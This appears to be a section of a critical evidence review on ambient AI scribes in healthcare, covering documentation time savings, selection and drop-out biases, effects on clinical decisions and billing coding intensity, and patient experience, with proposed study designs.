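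Clinicians finished notes on time much more often from the start, and by day 10 the odds of a delay had fallen by about two-thirds. But anyone who stopped evaluating the tool at that point would have recommended abandoning it. Clinicians may have been working late to close notes that they would previously have left open, or they may still have been learning the software.

In this study, a remote human assistant reviewed and finalised the notes that the AI had drafted, so clinicians had help with checking that most scribe users don't get. Only 66 of the 181 eligible clinicians signed up, and fifty days is too soon to know whether the gain lasts.

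The emergency department study by Preiksaitis and colleagues covers a 13-month rollout at Stanford with 100 physicians and 10,344 patient encounters. Physicians chose whether to use the scribe for each encounter, and used it in 18.2% of them. Scribe use was associated with 73 fewer seconds of documentation per encounter during the shift and 9 more seconds after it.

Preiksaitis and colleagues calculate that a physician who used the scribe for 20 patients in an eight-hour shift would save about 24 minutes. At the actual usage rate of 18.2%, the saving would be less than four and a half minutes (20 × 0.182 × 73 seconds).

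Physicians tended to use the scribe for younger and less seriously ill patients, so simpler cases might explain the shorter times. The researchers adjusted for age, urgency and other factors, then checked whether scribe use was also linked to time spent on tasks such as ordering tests. Simpler cases should have shortened those tasks too, but the researchers found little sign that they were shorter.

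When each physician's encounters were randomly relabeled as scribed or unscribed, the apparent time saving vanished. This rules out a fluke of the statistical model, but physicians may still have preferred to use the scribe for easy cases. The test can't exclude that explanation because relabeling breaks any link between scribe use and easy cases as well as the link between scribe use and time.

The data cover 13 months, but they also don't represent 13 months of experience for each physician. The team reports one average saving for the whole period, which doesn't show whether an individual's saving grew or shrank. According to Wolfe and Welsh, the top 10% of users accounted for 70.5% of the scribed encounters in the first eight months, so the department's early experience came mostly from a few heavy users.

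### Novelty, volunteers and drop-out

A novelty effect is an improvement that comes from having something new and fades as people get used to it. Clinicians also get faster with practice, so satisfaction may be highest in the first month while time savings are still growing. In that case, a single survey at 30 days would overstate lasting satisfaction and understate lasting time savings.

Vendors' updates can also shift results partway through a study. Afshar and Baumann describe how UW Health checks its usage and documentation data for such sudden changes on a rolling two-week basis.

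Clinicians who struggle with notes or like new technology are more likely to volunteer for scribe studies, which usually skews the results in the scribe's favour. The UCSF study covered 18.7% of eligible physicians, although many of the others joined later. The UCLA and Wisconsin trials randomised volunteers, which makes the comparison between them fair but doesn't show what would happen if a hospital gave scribes to clinicians who never asked for one.

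Results for heavy users come from an even more selected group. In the study by Rotenstein and colleagues, adopters who used the scribe in at least half their visits saved 27.3 minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours, and the other adopters saved 9.8. A hospital that budgeted on the first figure would expect 70% more than the 16.0-minute average for all adopters. People tend to keep using a tool that works for them, so requiring everyone else to use it more might not save them as much time.

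Rotenstein and colleagues report that only about 32% of adopters used the scribe that often. Vendors could not supply usage data for 452 of the 1,809 adopters, and the analysis counted them in the lower-use group. Among adopters with known usage, 43% were heavy users. A report on how much clinicians use a scribe should say how many have missing usage data, because the way they are counted can change the result by ten percentage points.

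*Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* (Bruce, 2026) reports that pajama time fell by "up to 16.6%" and that nurse practitioners and other non-physician clinicians gained 2.5 times as much time a day as physicians. Headlines often feature "up to" figures like these, which describe the group or measure that did best. Closing a chart sooner also doesn't necessarily mean spending fewer minutes on it.

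Drop-out can inflate reported satisfaction, just as it inflates reported trust. Suppose a hospital offers scribes to 100 clinicians, and a year later 70 answer a survey and 56 of them are satisfied. The reported rate is 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 56%, if all 30 who didn't answer were dissatisfied, to 86%, if all 30 were satisfied. A hospital should publish this range and try hardest to reach the clinicians who have stopped using the tool.

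For the same reason, the main result should be an average over everyone who was offered a scribe, including those who declined it or used it only twice. A hospital needs this average to decide whether to buy licences. Results for heavy users are a useful addition, for instance when deciding which clinicians to train first.

### What a 12-month study should collect

Kaiser Permanente seems to have the longest well-documented follow-up. Medical Economics' *Take note* (2026) reports that 7,260 of its physicians used scribes in more than 2.5 million patient encounters over 14 months. Harvey and colleagues cite a one-year follow-up from the same organisation that found scribes saved 15,700 hours. If both figures describe the same programme, scribes saved about 23 seconds per encounter, or just over two hours per physician over the whole period.

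Studies have tracked well-being for less time than they have tracked time savings. The Wisconsin trial measured burnout for 24 weeks, and the UCLA trial for two months. Rotenstein and colleagues plotted time savings up to 16 months after adoption, but consider their estimates robust only for the first five months.

A 12-month study should start before clinicians know who will get a scribe, because the news itself may change how they answer.

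| What to collect | From whom | When |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford index, task load and overall satisfaction, in identical wording each time | Everyone offered a scribe, and the comparison group | Before the offer, then at 1, 3, 6 and 12 months |
| Note time, total record-system time and after-hours time | Everyone, from activity logs | Monthly, from three months before the start |
| Share of visits with the scribe, and the date and reason if a clinician stops | Everyone offered a scribe | Monthly |
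| Observation of whole clinic sessions | A random sample from both groups | Before the start, and at 12 months |
| Software updates, new templates and staffing changes | The hospital and the vendor | Whenever they happen |

The surveys should ask about work in general, without naming the product, and someone other than the vendor should send them. Clinicians who leave the hospital should stay in the analysis, because burnout leads some clinicians to resign. The study should also sample drafts and signed notes, since documentation time may fall simply because clinicians have stopped checking the drafts.

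It is difficult to keep a comparison group for a full year when the clinicians in it want the tool. A hospital that can afford licences for only half its clinicians could assign them by lottery and promise the rest access after 12 months. If it refuses a lottery, it can follow non-adopters in the same specialties, as Rotenstein and colleagues did, but the evidence will be weaker.

The number of participants a study needs depends on the measure. The Wisconsin team calculated that 66 people, each surveyed repeatedly, would give an 85% chance of detecting a moderate change in average scores. A study that compared a single survey from each person would need about 390 answers per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% burned out in one group and 40% in the other. If only 60% of participants answered at 12 months, the same share that answered at 30 days in the study by Olson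 and colleagues, the hospital would have to enrol about 650 clinicians in each group.

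## Effects on clinical decisions, diagnoses and billing codes

Using an AI scribe may change a patient's diagnosis or prescription, even when it saves the doctor time and produces an accurate note. Decision impact covers any change in diagnoses, orders, prescriptions, referrals or follow-up that results from using the tool. It also includes changes in billing codes, because clinicians and coders choose them from the same note.

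### Three ways a documentation tool can change a decision

Suppose a woman tells her doctor that she is tired and has gained five kilos. Without a scribe, the doctor types "tired, weight up" after the visit, wonders what links the two, and orders a thyroid test. With a scribe, the doctor reads a fluent draft that attributes the tiredness to stress, which they had discussed, and signs it without doing the writing that would have made her think about the link.

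The signed note can then affect another clinician's decision. A colleague who sees the same patient two months later reads that stress explains the tiredness and does not look for another cause. The colleague never heard the conversation, so nothing prompts them to ask about weight.

Some tools also suggest orders, diagnoses or billing codes. These suggestions could have improved the care of the patient in this conversation, for example by proposing a thyroid test, or made it worse by proposing an unnecessary scan. Trials of other AI tools have found effects in both directions. According to epocrates' *AI decision support sharpens primary care notes, treatment plans* (2026), AI suggestions during routine visits at 16 primary care clinics improved clinicians' notes and treatment plans. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians worked through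 six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but the half with access to a version containing deliberate, clinically significant errors scored lower on diagnostic reasoning.

### The note as an aid to reasoning

*Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes* credits the physician Lawrence Weed with introducing the SOAP note layout in 1968, and argues that charting became more of a burden as administrators, regulators and payers added demands. An AI scribe takes over the clerical work these demands created, but it also drafts the assessment, the section where the doctor has to commit to an explanation of the patient's problem.

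The assessment also seems to be the part of the note that scribes write worst. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* analysed discussion threads in which clinicians said that scribes handled the patient's history well but that the assessment and plan were often "borderline useless". These comments can't show how often this happens. If the clinicians are right, though, a useless assessment may harm the doctor's reasoning less than a plausible one, because the doctor has to write their own.

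One remedy is to have doctors think before the software offers an answer. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* recommends that scribes prompt physicians to confirm or refine key conclusions instead of filling them in. Talwalkar, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe*, tested a similar sequence with first-year medical students at Yale. Each student interviewed and examined an actor, then wrote a note alone. Afterward, 47 volunteers received an AI scribe's note of the same visit and could revise their own notes. Trained raters scored both versions without knowing which was which.

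The students' assessments scored about the same before and after they saw the AI note (79.3 and 78.7 out of 100 on average). Scores for the plan fell from 81.9 to 76.6, but this drop could be due to chance. The largest change was in the chief complaint, the line that states why the patient came, where scores fell from 69.1 to 59.6. This was probably because only 8 of the 47 AI notes gave the duration of the symptom in that line.

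Talwalkar and colleagues suggest that the scribe did little harm because the students had to form their own judgement first. The study can't confirm this, because no group saw the AI note first, the way doctors using a scribe normally do. Five of the 47 students lost at least 20 points overall, so the draft may have misled a few people even though the average didn't change.

### Depression care at 20,302 annual check-ups

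In the largest study of clinical decisions made with scribes, *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use*, Castro, McCoy and colleagues (2026) compared notes from 20,302 annual primary care visits at two academic health systems in eastern Massachusetts. At every visit, the patient had filled in the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. The researchers identified visits with an AI scribe by the patient's recorded consent. They matched these visits on age, sex, race and earlier depression diagnoses with three comparison groups: visits with a human scribe, visits in the same period without a scribe, and visits from the year before without a scribe.

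To measure the mental health content of the notes, the study used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to score each note from 0 to 10 for symptoms in six areas. One area, negative valence, covers states such as fear and sadness. The study also counted visits with a depression diagnosis code, an antidepressant prescription or a referral for behavioral health care.

| | AI scribe | Human scribe | No scribe, same period | No scribe, year before |
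|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 5,076 | 5,075 | 5,075 | 5,076 |
| Average note length, in characters | 13,629 | 16,252 | 7,932 | 7,489 |
| Negative valence score | 2.05 | 1.79 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| Depression code | 447 (9%) | 587 (12%) | 604 (12%) | 535 (11%) |
| Antidepressant prescription | 275 (5%) | 313 (6%) | 317 (6%) | 319 (6%) |
| Behavioral health referral | 151 (3%) | 133 (3%) | 150 (3%) | 113 (2%) |
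| Any of the three | 708 (14%) | 843 (17%) | 855 (17%) | 805 (16%) |

Notes made with an AI scribe had the highest symptom scores in all six areas, but clinicians recorded a depression diagnosis, prescription or referral at 14% of these visits, compared with 17% of visits without a scribe in the same period. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the odds ratio was 0.83 (95% interval 0.72 to 0.95), where 1 would mean no difference.

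Castro and colleagues had expected more treatment because they reasoned that doctors who record more symptoms would respond to more of them. They suggest automation may make clinicians less active, much as autopilot can erode pilots' skills.

The finding is weaker evidence of worse care than it first appears, because nearly all of the gap is in diagnosis codes. The AI group had 157 fewer visits with a depression code than the unscribed group from the same period, which is more than the difference of 147 visits in the combined outcome. The parts don't add up to the total because a visit can count under several headings. Referrals were almost identical, and the difference in prescriptions was not statistically significant. A doctor can discuss a patient's low mood at a check-up and leave the code off the bill, so part of the gap may reflect a change in coding rather than care.

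Castro and colleagues' methods describe the prescription component of the combined outcome as new antidepressants, but the AI group had only 52 new prescriptions. Adding the 447 codes and 151 referrals gives 650, fewer than the 708 visits reported as meeting the combined outcome. The outcome must therefore include prescription renewals, which are a poor sign of whether a doctor noticed something that day.

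The groups also differed despite the matching, with 17% of patients in the AI group having a depression code from the previous two years, against 20% in the unscribed group. Patients with such a code had about 21 times the odds of the combined outcome, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the imbalance explains about 1.3 of the 2.9 percentage points between the groups. The adjusted odds ratio accounts for the imbalance and corresponds to the other 1.6 points, or about 16 visits in 1,000.

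GPT-4o scored symptoms from the notes alone, so its scores reflect what was documented, not how patients felt. Patients' own questionnaire scores averaged 1.2 in every group, and 5% in every group scored 10 or more, a common cutoff for moderate depression. The patients with AI-scribed notes were therefore probably no more distressed than the rest, even though their notes included more about distress. Length alone can't explain the higher scores, because the human scribes' notes were even longer. But nobody checked the notes against a recording, so the AI scribes may have captured symptoms that doctors usually leave out, or overstated them.

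Human scribes are the most useful comparison for testing the idea that writing aids thinking. Doctors with a human scribe don't write the note either, yet they recorded a depression diagnosis, prescription or referral as often as doctors without a scribe. If handing over the writing were enough to make doctors less attentive, those with human scribes should have recorded these less often. Castro and colleagues respond that attentiveness may depend on the kind of scribe, which is possible, since a doctor may brief a person more actively than an AI scribe.

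Scribe use was not randomized, and Castro and colleagues had no data on individual clinicians. If doctors who rarely code depression were quicker to adopt scribes, the same gap would appear even if no one's behavior changed. A follow-up study could compare each doctor's visits before and after adoption. It could also measure how many of the 519 patients in the AI and unscribed groups who scored 10 or more on the questionnaire got treatment or a follow-up appointment. Fewer depression codes among people without symptoms may be an improvement.

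### Drafts that could mislead the next clinician

A pre-anaesthetic assessment is a good place to check whether a drafting tool harms a later clinician's decisions, because an anaesthetist relies on it to plan care for a patient they may barely know. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Bilingual On-Premises AI Agent for Clinical Drafting*, built Y-KNOT for Severance Hospital in Seoul. It drafts these assessments and emergency discharge summaries from the patient's existing records. Two physicians each rated 100 draft assessments on several scales and judged whether each draft would improve medical decisions, worsen them or have no effect.

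Of their 200 ratings of the effect on decision-making, 69 (34.5%) were positive, 98 (49%) reported no impact and 33 (16.5%) were negative. The negative ratings are the "one in six" that Coiera and Fraile-Navarro cited, but positive ratings were not the majority.

"One in six" is the share of ratings, not drafts. Kim and colleagues did not report how often the two physicians objected to the same draft. The number of drafts that worried at least one physician could be anywhere from about 17 of the 100, if both objected to the same ones, to 33, if they never objected to the same one.

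Kim and colleagues left medical judgement out of the drafts, including the anaesthetist's opinion, advice on premedication and the grade of surgical risk, because they considered it risky for a language model to supply. The negative ratings therefore concern background facts, such as past illnesses, medications and test results. If a draft omits a blood thinner, the anaesthetic plan can change even though the software recommended nothing.

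The study can't show how often such drafts change decisions in practice, because the raters imagined an effect and made no decisions themselves. They also had no human-written assessments for comparison, and those might have misled someone in one case out of six too. The model was small (8 billion parameters) and chosen for speed and cost. Its discharge summaries scored higher for safety than its assessments (4.73 out of 5, against 3.88), so the result may reflect the difficulty of writing assessments as much as the quality of the software.

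Another AI tool may also read the note next. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* tested what happens when a note mentions a diagnosis that the record doesn't support. A patient's repeated questions might be the only reason a doctor writes that a cancer's return is unlikely, but software might take this to mean that the doctor is considering a recurrence.

In one study, a model added one unsupported diagnosis, worded as a possibility, to an existing note in each of 300 real hospital records from before the era of language models. Other models then summarised the whole record. The main model tested repeated the added diagnosis in 24.6% of summaries when it was related to the patient's main illness and in 16.1% when it was not. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. Standard quality scores for the summaries did not detect the problem.

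A clinician on the team reviewed 24 of these cases and considered 14 of the additions truly unsupported. Seven of the 14 reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of those would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. These figures describe what happens after a false possibility enters the record, not how often scribes put one there, and no doctor acted on the summaries.

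### Experiments that ask clinicians to decide

Most comparisons of AI and human documents ask clinicians for their opinion of the text. In *Physician- versus Large Language Model-Generated Clinical Summaries in the Emergency Department*, 21 emergency physicians rated pairs of summaries for accuracy, completeness and usefulness, and chose the one they preferred. TechTarget reports on a pilot of AI-drafted discharge summaries in which physicians rated 88% as having no potential for harm. Omissions were frequent, but the researchers concluded that these didn't alter immediate decisions. A physician who already knows the patient can judge this fairly well, but a doctor who receives the summary a week later doesn't have the knowledge to fill in what was left out.

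A few experiments have measured what clinicians do with the information. Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, gave eight physicians the records of the same eight heart failure patients and a 19-item questionnaire about each patient's history. For some patients they also had an AI summary. Accuracy was almost the same with the summary (86.7%) and without it (88.1%), and physicians relied on the summary alone for 69.5% of questions. The experiment shows that the summary didn't mislead these eight physicians about facts in the patients' histories, such as past cardiac procedures, but it didn't test whether the summary affected their treatment choices.

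*The Effect of Information Summarisation and Visualisation Versus Access to More Notes* (Steinsbekk, Emén and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring clinical decisions. It randomly assigned 93 physicians in Norway to one of three versions of a digital record, and 90 of them contributed data. Each physician read three complex real cases and wrote a summary and a care plan, which were scored against criteria set by experts. Physicians who saw notes from several sources did no better than those who saw notes from one (a difference of 0.5 points, 95% interval −2.3 to 3.3). Those who also had summaries and visual displays scored about 7 points higher than the single-source group. The way the record was presented changed the plans physicians wrote, and an evaluation of scribes would need to look for the same effect.

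In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues at Duke tested an AI tool that searches a patient's record and answers questions with links to the source. Twenty clinicians and staff from seven specialties each completed ten realistic tasks, five with the tool and five without, in random order. Senior physicians who did not know which tasks involved the tool scored the results from 0 to 10.

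Tasks took 37.6% less time with the tool, and the quality of the work was not meaningfully worse. Gao and colleagues had defined a meaningful drop in advance as half a point, on a scale where a full point separates, for example, no clinically significant error from one of moderate relevance. People evaluating scribes could also set such a margin before seeing the results. But a rare dangerous mistake can go unnoticed in an average score, and the physician who judged each set of tasks had also written those tasks.

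Software can run a cheaper version of the same test. *DistillNote* (2025) measured how well a model could identify patients with heart failure from AI summaries instead of the full notes. The summaries were 36% to 79% shorter, and the model's ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients fell by only 1.2% to 4.0%. This kind of test can screen out summaries that lose critical information, but it could miss a summary that keeps every sign of heart failure and omits the allergy that determines the treatment.

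These experiments tested summaries and search tools. None compared clinicians who read a scribe's draft of a visit with clinicians who read the note that the patient's own doctor wrote.

### Measuring the decision-change rate

A hospital or research team could answer that question directly. With patients' consent, an AI scribe would draft a note for each visit while the doctor wrote the usual one without seeing the draft. The organisers would then put both notes into the same template.

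Next, they would recruit two groups of clinicians, matched on specialty and experience, who had never met the patients. For each visit, one group would read the AI draft and the other the human note. The groups would swap for half the visits, so that a group of unusually cautious doctors couldn't bias the result. Nobody would read both versions of the same visit. Each reader would write down the most likely diagnosis, the alternatives they would want to rule out, and a plan with tests, drugs, doses, referrals and follow-up.

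Readers also need a realistic time limit, because a doctor with unlimited time may find a detail that a busy one would miss. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians took more than seven minutes on average to read a simulated patient's notes, which is most of a standard ten-minute GP appointment.

A panel would then compare the two readers' answers for each visit and decide whether any difference could matter to the patient. The panel would have the recording but wouldn't know who had read which note. Treating a suspected clot instead of a pulled muscle would matter, for example, but ordering a blood test a day later usually wouldn't. The decision-change rate is the share of compared visits with a difference that matters.

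That rate needs a baseline, because two doctors often choose different plans after reading the same note. The organisers can measure this baseline by having a third clinician also read the human note. In a hypothetical test with 100 visits, the results might look like this.

| Readers compared | Visits | Differences that matter | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One read the AI draft, the other the human note | 100 | 18 | 18% |
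| Both read the human note | 100 | 11 | 11% |

Decisions changed in 18% of visits, but doctors would have disagreed in 11% anyway, so the draft accounts for about 7 extra changes per 100 visits. With only 100 visits, the 95% interval for that estimate is roughly −3 to 17, so the test couldn't rule out that the draft made no difference. About 400 visits would give an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point gap.

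A changed decision may also be a better one. If the doctor forgot to write down a penicillin allergy and the scribe included it, readers of the AI draft would choose the safer antibiotic. The panel should therefore judge which of the two plans was safer, and the organisers should report how many changes made the plan safer and how many made it less safe. They could also have another group read the AI note after the treating doctor has corrected it, to see how many of the harmful changes remain.

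This test measures only how the note affects people who read it. It can't detect whether doctors think less when they no longer write the note themselves. To test that, researchers could randomly assign doctors to write their own notes or edit a scribe's drafts, then have actors present scripted cases with known diagnoses. If doctors with a scribe missed more of the diagnoses, handing over the writing would be the likely cause. A third group could write a one-line assessment before seeing the draft, as the Yale students did with their whole note, to test whether that is enough to prevent the additional missed diagnoses.

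### Why billing codes matter, and what happened at one hospital

In the United States, the price of an ordinary office visit depends on its level, from 1 to 5. Since 2021, the level has depended mainly on how complex the doctor's decisions were or how much time the visit took. Coding intensity describes how high the billed levels are, how many diagnoses are on the bill, and how serious those diagnoses are. It can rise because patients are sicker, doctors do more, records are more complete, or the codes overstate what happened.

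Advisory Board's *AI scribes can save providers time, but are the costs worth it?* (2026) gives three ways that scribes raise billing, described by Bobby DuPre, a medical informatics chief at the health system FMOL Health. An exhausted doctor may write only enough to support a level 3 visit, while a scribe records the detail that supports a level 4 or 5 visit. Scribes also suggest codes the doctor might not have thought of. A doctor who finishes notes sooner may also see more patients.

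The best-controlled estimate comes from the University of California, San Francisco. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared changes in billing among 698 physicians who adopted a scribe with changes among 867 who did not, over 1.2 million visits. It measured billing in relative value units (RVUs), the points that Medicare and other US payers use to price a doctor's work. Adopters billed 1.81 more RVUs a week than non-adopters (95% interval 0.86 to 2.75) and saw 0.80 more patients a week (0.05 to 1.56). The two groups had followed similar trends before adoption.

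Becker's *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs* reports these gains as 5.8% more RVUs and 2.8% more visits, citing an accompanying editorial by two Stanford researchers. These figures imply that RVUs per visit rose by about 3%, so roughly half of the extra billing came from more visits and half from higher billing per visit. The hospital did not require adopters to see more patients.

The adopters' claim denial rate did not rise, and the editorial cites this as evidence that scribes raise income without compromising billing integrity. This evidence is weak because insurers usually check the claims they review against the note, and if a scribe's note exaggerated the visit, the code would match the note. Insurers can also pay for a visit at a lower level without denying the claim. Holmgren and colleagues say they couldn't tell whether the extra RVUs reflect more services, more accurate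 coding or upcoding (billing for more than the visit justified). They also studied a single health system whose physicians chose whether to adopt.

The extra revenue from AI scribes is modest at Medicare's prices. Holmgren and colleagues estimate it at $3,044 a year per physician, assuming 52 working weeks. Hannah Neprash, a health economist at the University of Minnesota, says in NIHCM's *Exclusive Interview with the Researcher* that a scribe costs $300 to $500 a month, or $3,600 to $6,000 a year. A hospital that relied on these gains alone would lose money unless private insurers paid it considerably more than Medicare. Advisory Board reports an even smaller gain of half an extra visit a week and $167 a month from the five-centre study by Rotenstein and colleagues.

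### Six health systems and a change in the rules

The most widely discussed figures on coding intensity come from Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*. Trilliant, a health data company, examined insurance claims from 2018 to 2024 for six large US health systems that had publicly announced they were adopting scribes. The table shows the share of visits billed at level 4 or 5.

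| Health system | New patients, 2018 | New patients, 2024 | Established patients, 2018 | Established patients, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51.3% | 64.8% | 59.8% | 67.2% |
| B | 42.9% | 57.6% | 40.9% | 52.7% |
| C | 60.5% | 80.0% | 65.3% | 72.9% |
| D | 44.5% | 63.7% | 50.4% | 60.2% |
| E | 47.5% | 67.0% | 56.6% | 64.6% |
| F | 43.7% | 60.2% | 47.8% | 57.7% |

Trilliant summarises the increase as 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 for established ones. That is a large change, but the study is weak evidence that scribes caused it. It has no comparison group of health systems without scribes, which became common only towards the end of the period. The rules for choosing a billing level also changed in 2021, halfway through the period, and now depend less on how much history and examination the doctor records.

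Coding intensity was also rising elsewhere. An earlier Trilliant analysis found that the share of physician office visits billed at level 4 for established patients rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023, and that levels also rose in emergency departments and urgent care centres. In an interview for Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?*, Trilliant's research chief, Allison Oakes, said that the six systems had started using scribes at different times. Researchers could therefore test whether coding intensity jumped at each system when it adopted scribes, compared with systems that had not yet adopted them.

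### Fuller records or inflated codes

Trilliant thinks the rise mostly reflects doctors who used to underbill and now bill for all the work they do. It argues that fraud on this scale would require a conspiracy among unrelated health systems or vendors. But a few vendors sell the same products to many hospitals, and every hospital gains from higher codes, so a single software default that favors higher codes could raise billing across those hospitals without a conspiracy. Trilliant also has a commercial reason to prefer the charitable interpretation, because its main customers are hospitals and health systems.

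It is still plausible that AI scribes raise billing levels by making notes more complete. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) point out in *Policy brief* that busy clinicians often leave out long-standing conditions or understate how complex a decision was. For example, a doctor who adjusts insulin, checks kidney results and discusses a new heart drug, but writes only "diabetes, continue plan", has done work that justifies a higher billing level than the note supports. A scribe that records the conversation would document that work, so the visit would be billed at the correct level.

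Paige Nong and Neprash warned in *JAMA Health Forum* in January 2026 that the extra spending may not improve care and may only justify a higher-paying code for an otherwise identical visit, according to Becker's. Neprash adds in the NIHCM interview that a scribe could turn a preventive check-up into a problem visit, which the patient might discover only when the bill arrives. In Trilliant's data on established patients, the share of high-level visits rose most between 2021 and 2024 in the category that includes routine check-ups and screening, from 46.6% to 62.9%. That fits the warning, but the share could have risen for other reasons.

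Advisory Board quotes Caroline Pearson, who runs the Peterson Health Technology Institute, as saying that investors, insurers and providers all agreed in private that scribes increase coding intensity. Their agreement doesn't establish whether the higher codes are wrong.

The incentives also depend on how insurers pay. Under payment per visit, the clinic earns more when a visit is billed at a higher level. Medicare Advantage pays private plans a set amount for each member, which is higher when the record lists more serious diagnoses. The clinic benefits only if its contract shares the gain. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky cite a study at Texas Oncology in which documented diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit with a scribe. Longer diagnosis lists also make patients look sicker on paper, which can distort comparisons of their outcomes.

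Insurers have begun to respond. Since October 2025, Cigna has automatically paid many level 4 and 5 claims one level lower unless the documentation clearly supports the higher level. Advisory Board estimates that such reductions average about $50 a visit. Billed RVUs will therefore overstate what the hospital receives, so evaluations should use the amounts actually paid.

### The chart audit that could tell them apart

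Claims data can't distinguish fuller records from inflated codes, because both produce the same bills. Auditors can tell them apart by comparing the recording with the signed note, and Dai, Kvedar and Polsky recommend doing this in random audits. Trilliant also points out that scribes leave evidence an auditor could check.

To run such an audit, a hospital would randomly assign consenting patients' visits to a scribe or to the doctor's usual way of writing notes, and record all the visits. Professional coders who did not know which visits had a scribe would then assign each visit two billing levels, one based on the recording and one on the signed note. The hospital would compare both with the level it had billed. Suppose two hospitals each audit 100 visits with a scribe and 100 without.

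| Visits at level 4 or 5, out of 100 | Hospital A, no scribe | Hospital A, scribe | Hospital B, no scribe | Hospital B, scribe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| According to the recording | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| According to the signed note | 40 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Billed | 40 | 50 | 40 | 50 |

Both hospitals bill 10 more high-level visits per 100 when they use a scribe. At hospital A, doctors without a scribe bill for less work than they have done, and the scribe's notes correct that. At hospital B, the scribe's notes make visits look more complex than they were. If a hospital's notes supported 40 high-level visits and it billed 50, the cause would more likely be the software's code suggestions or the billing office than the notes.

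The coders should compare the three levels visit by visit, because totals can hide errors in opposite directions. If ten visits were billed too high and ten others too low, the totals could match even though 20 bills were wrong.

Coders also need a rule for problems that come up in passing. If the doctor asks "How's the knee?" and the patient says "Fine", a draft may list "osteoarthritis, stable" as a problem the doctor managed. The knee is mentioned in the recording, but the doctor did nothing about it, so it should not raise the billing level. Visits billed by time also need checking against the record system's logs, since the recording doesn't include time the doctor spent reading results before the patient came in.

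When doctors use a scribe, the recordings might support higher billing levels, either because doctors explain more of their reasoning aloud or because they use the time they save to deal with another problem. Coders would have to work out which had happened, since only the second gives the patient more care. They can't check any of this if the hospital deletes the recording as soon as the doctor signs the note.

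## Effects on patients

An AI scribe may affect a patient during the visit, at the pharmacy the next day or, if nobody corrects an error, in hospital months later. Researchers have mostly measured effects during the visit. Later effects matter more to patients but are rarer and harder to trace to a note.

| Measure, from nearest to furthest | Example | What researchers have measured with scribes |
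|---|---|---|
| Experience of the visit | Did the doctor listen? | Several studies, mostly with single survey questions |
| Understanding of the plan | Can the patient state the new dose? | Opinions of clinicians and patients only |
| Disclosure of sensitive matters | Does the patient mention drinking? | Surveys and interviews about willingness |
| Care received on time | How soon did the referral go out? | How soon clinicians finish notes, and depression care in one study |
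| Medication errors | Did the patient take the wrong dose? | Errors in notes, not in what patients took |
| Return visits and admissions | Was the patient back within a week? | No known results |
| Harm and death | Did a missed allergy injure someone? | No known results |

Reviewers have found very little evidence on how AI scribes affect care quality, safety or clinical outcomes. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* screened 1,450 studies and kept six that tested scribes in routine care. Patients' satisfaction did not change significantly, and the six studies seldom addressed care quality or safety. The five-centre comparison by Rotenstein and colleagues did not assess clinical outcomes, according to ReachMD's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions* (2026). According to *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, a review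 of digital tools in emergency care, systematic reviews of AI documentation still call for evaluation of patient outcomes.

*Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters*, a hospital study published in September 2026, assessed documentation time, note quality, and the experience of clinicians and patients, but not clinical outcomes. The closest finding to a clinical result from 2026 is that of Castro and colleagues on depression care, which covers what doctors recorded and prescribed but not whether patients recovered.

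### Eye contact and time with the patient

In Tan's Singapore study, eye contact rose from 69.6% to 77.1% of the consultation, an increase of 7.4 percentage points after adjustment (95% interval 1.9 to 13.0). Eight of the nine clinicians looked at their patients more.

Clinicians looked at patients for an average of about 8.0 minutes per consultation without the scribe and 8.4 minutes with it, a small gain of roughly 24 seconds. Time spent looking elsewhere fell by about a minute, from 3.5 to 2.5, and the average consultation shortened from 11.5 minutes to 10.9.

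The hospital had built the scribe itself, and each clinician chose one clinic session for using it and one for ordinary typing. A clinician who wants the scribe to look good may glance up more often while being observed using it.

Surveyors also questioned 39 patients in the clinic straight after visits with the scribe, when patients may hesitate to criticise. Of these, 27 agreed that the doctor had focused on them more, and none expressed discomfort with the software, but about half were neutral on whether it had improved the visit. Nobody surveyed patients after visits without the scribe, so there is no baseline for comparing these answers.

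An evaluation led by Great Ormond Street Hospital (GOSH), a London children's hospital, covered more than 17,000 encounters in hospitals, GP practices, mental health services and ambulance teams, according to HTN's *GOSH shares study into AI scribe pilot across nine London NHS sites*. The hospital's own account is *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Direct interaction with patients rose by 23.5% and appointments became 8.2% shorter, according to HTN's *GOSH goes live with AI scribe in outpatient services* (2025).

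This was not a randomised trial. The sites used a scribe from TORTUS, which acknowledges that it supplied the product free and has a declared partnership with the hospital. The share of patients who answered the survey ranged from 11% to 71% by site, and where only 11% answered, they may differ from the patients who didn't. Another 8% of patients refused the scribe, and they are probably the people who would have minded it most.

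### Whether patients feel heard

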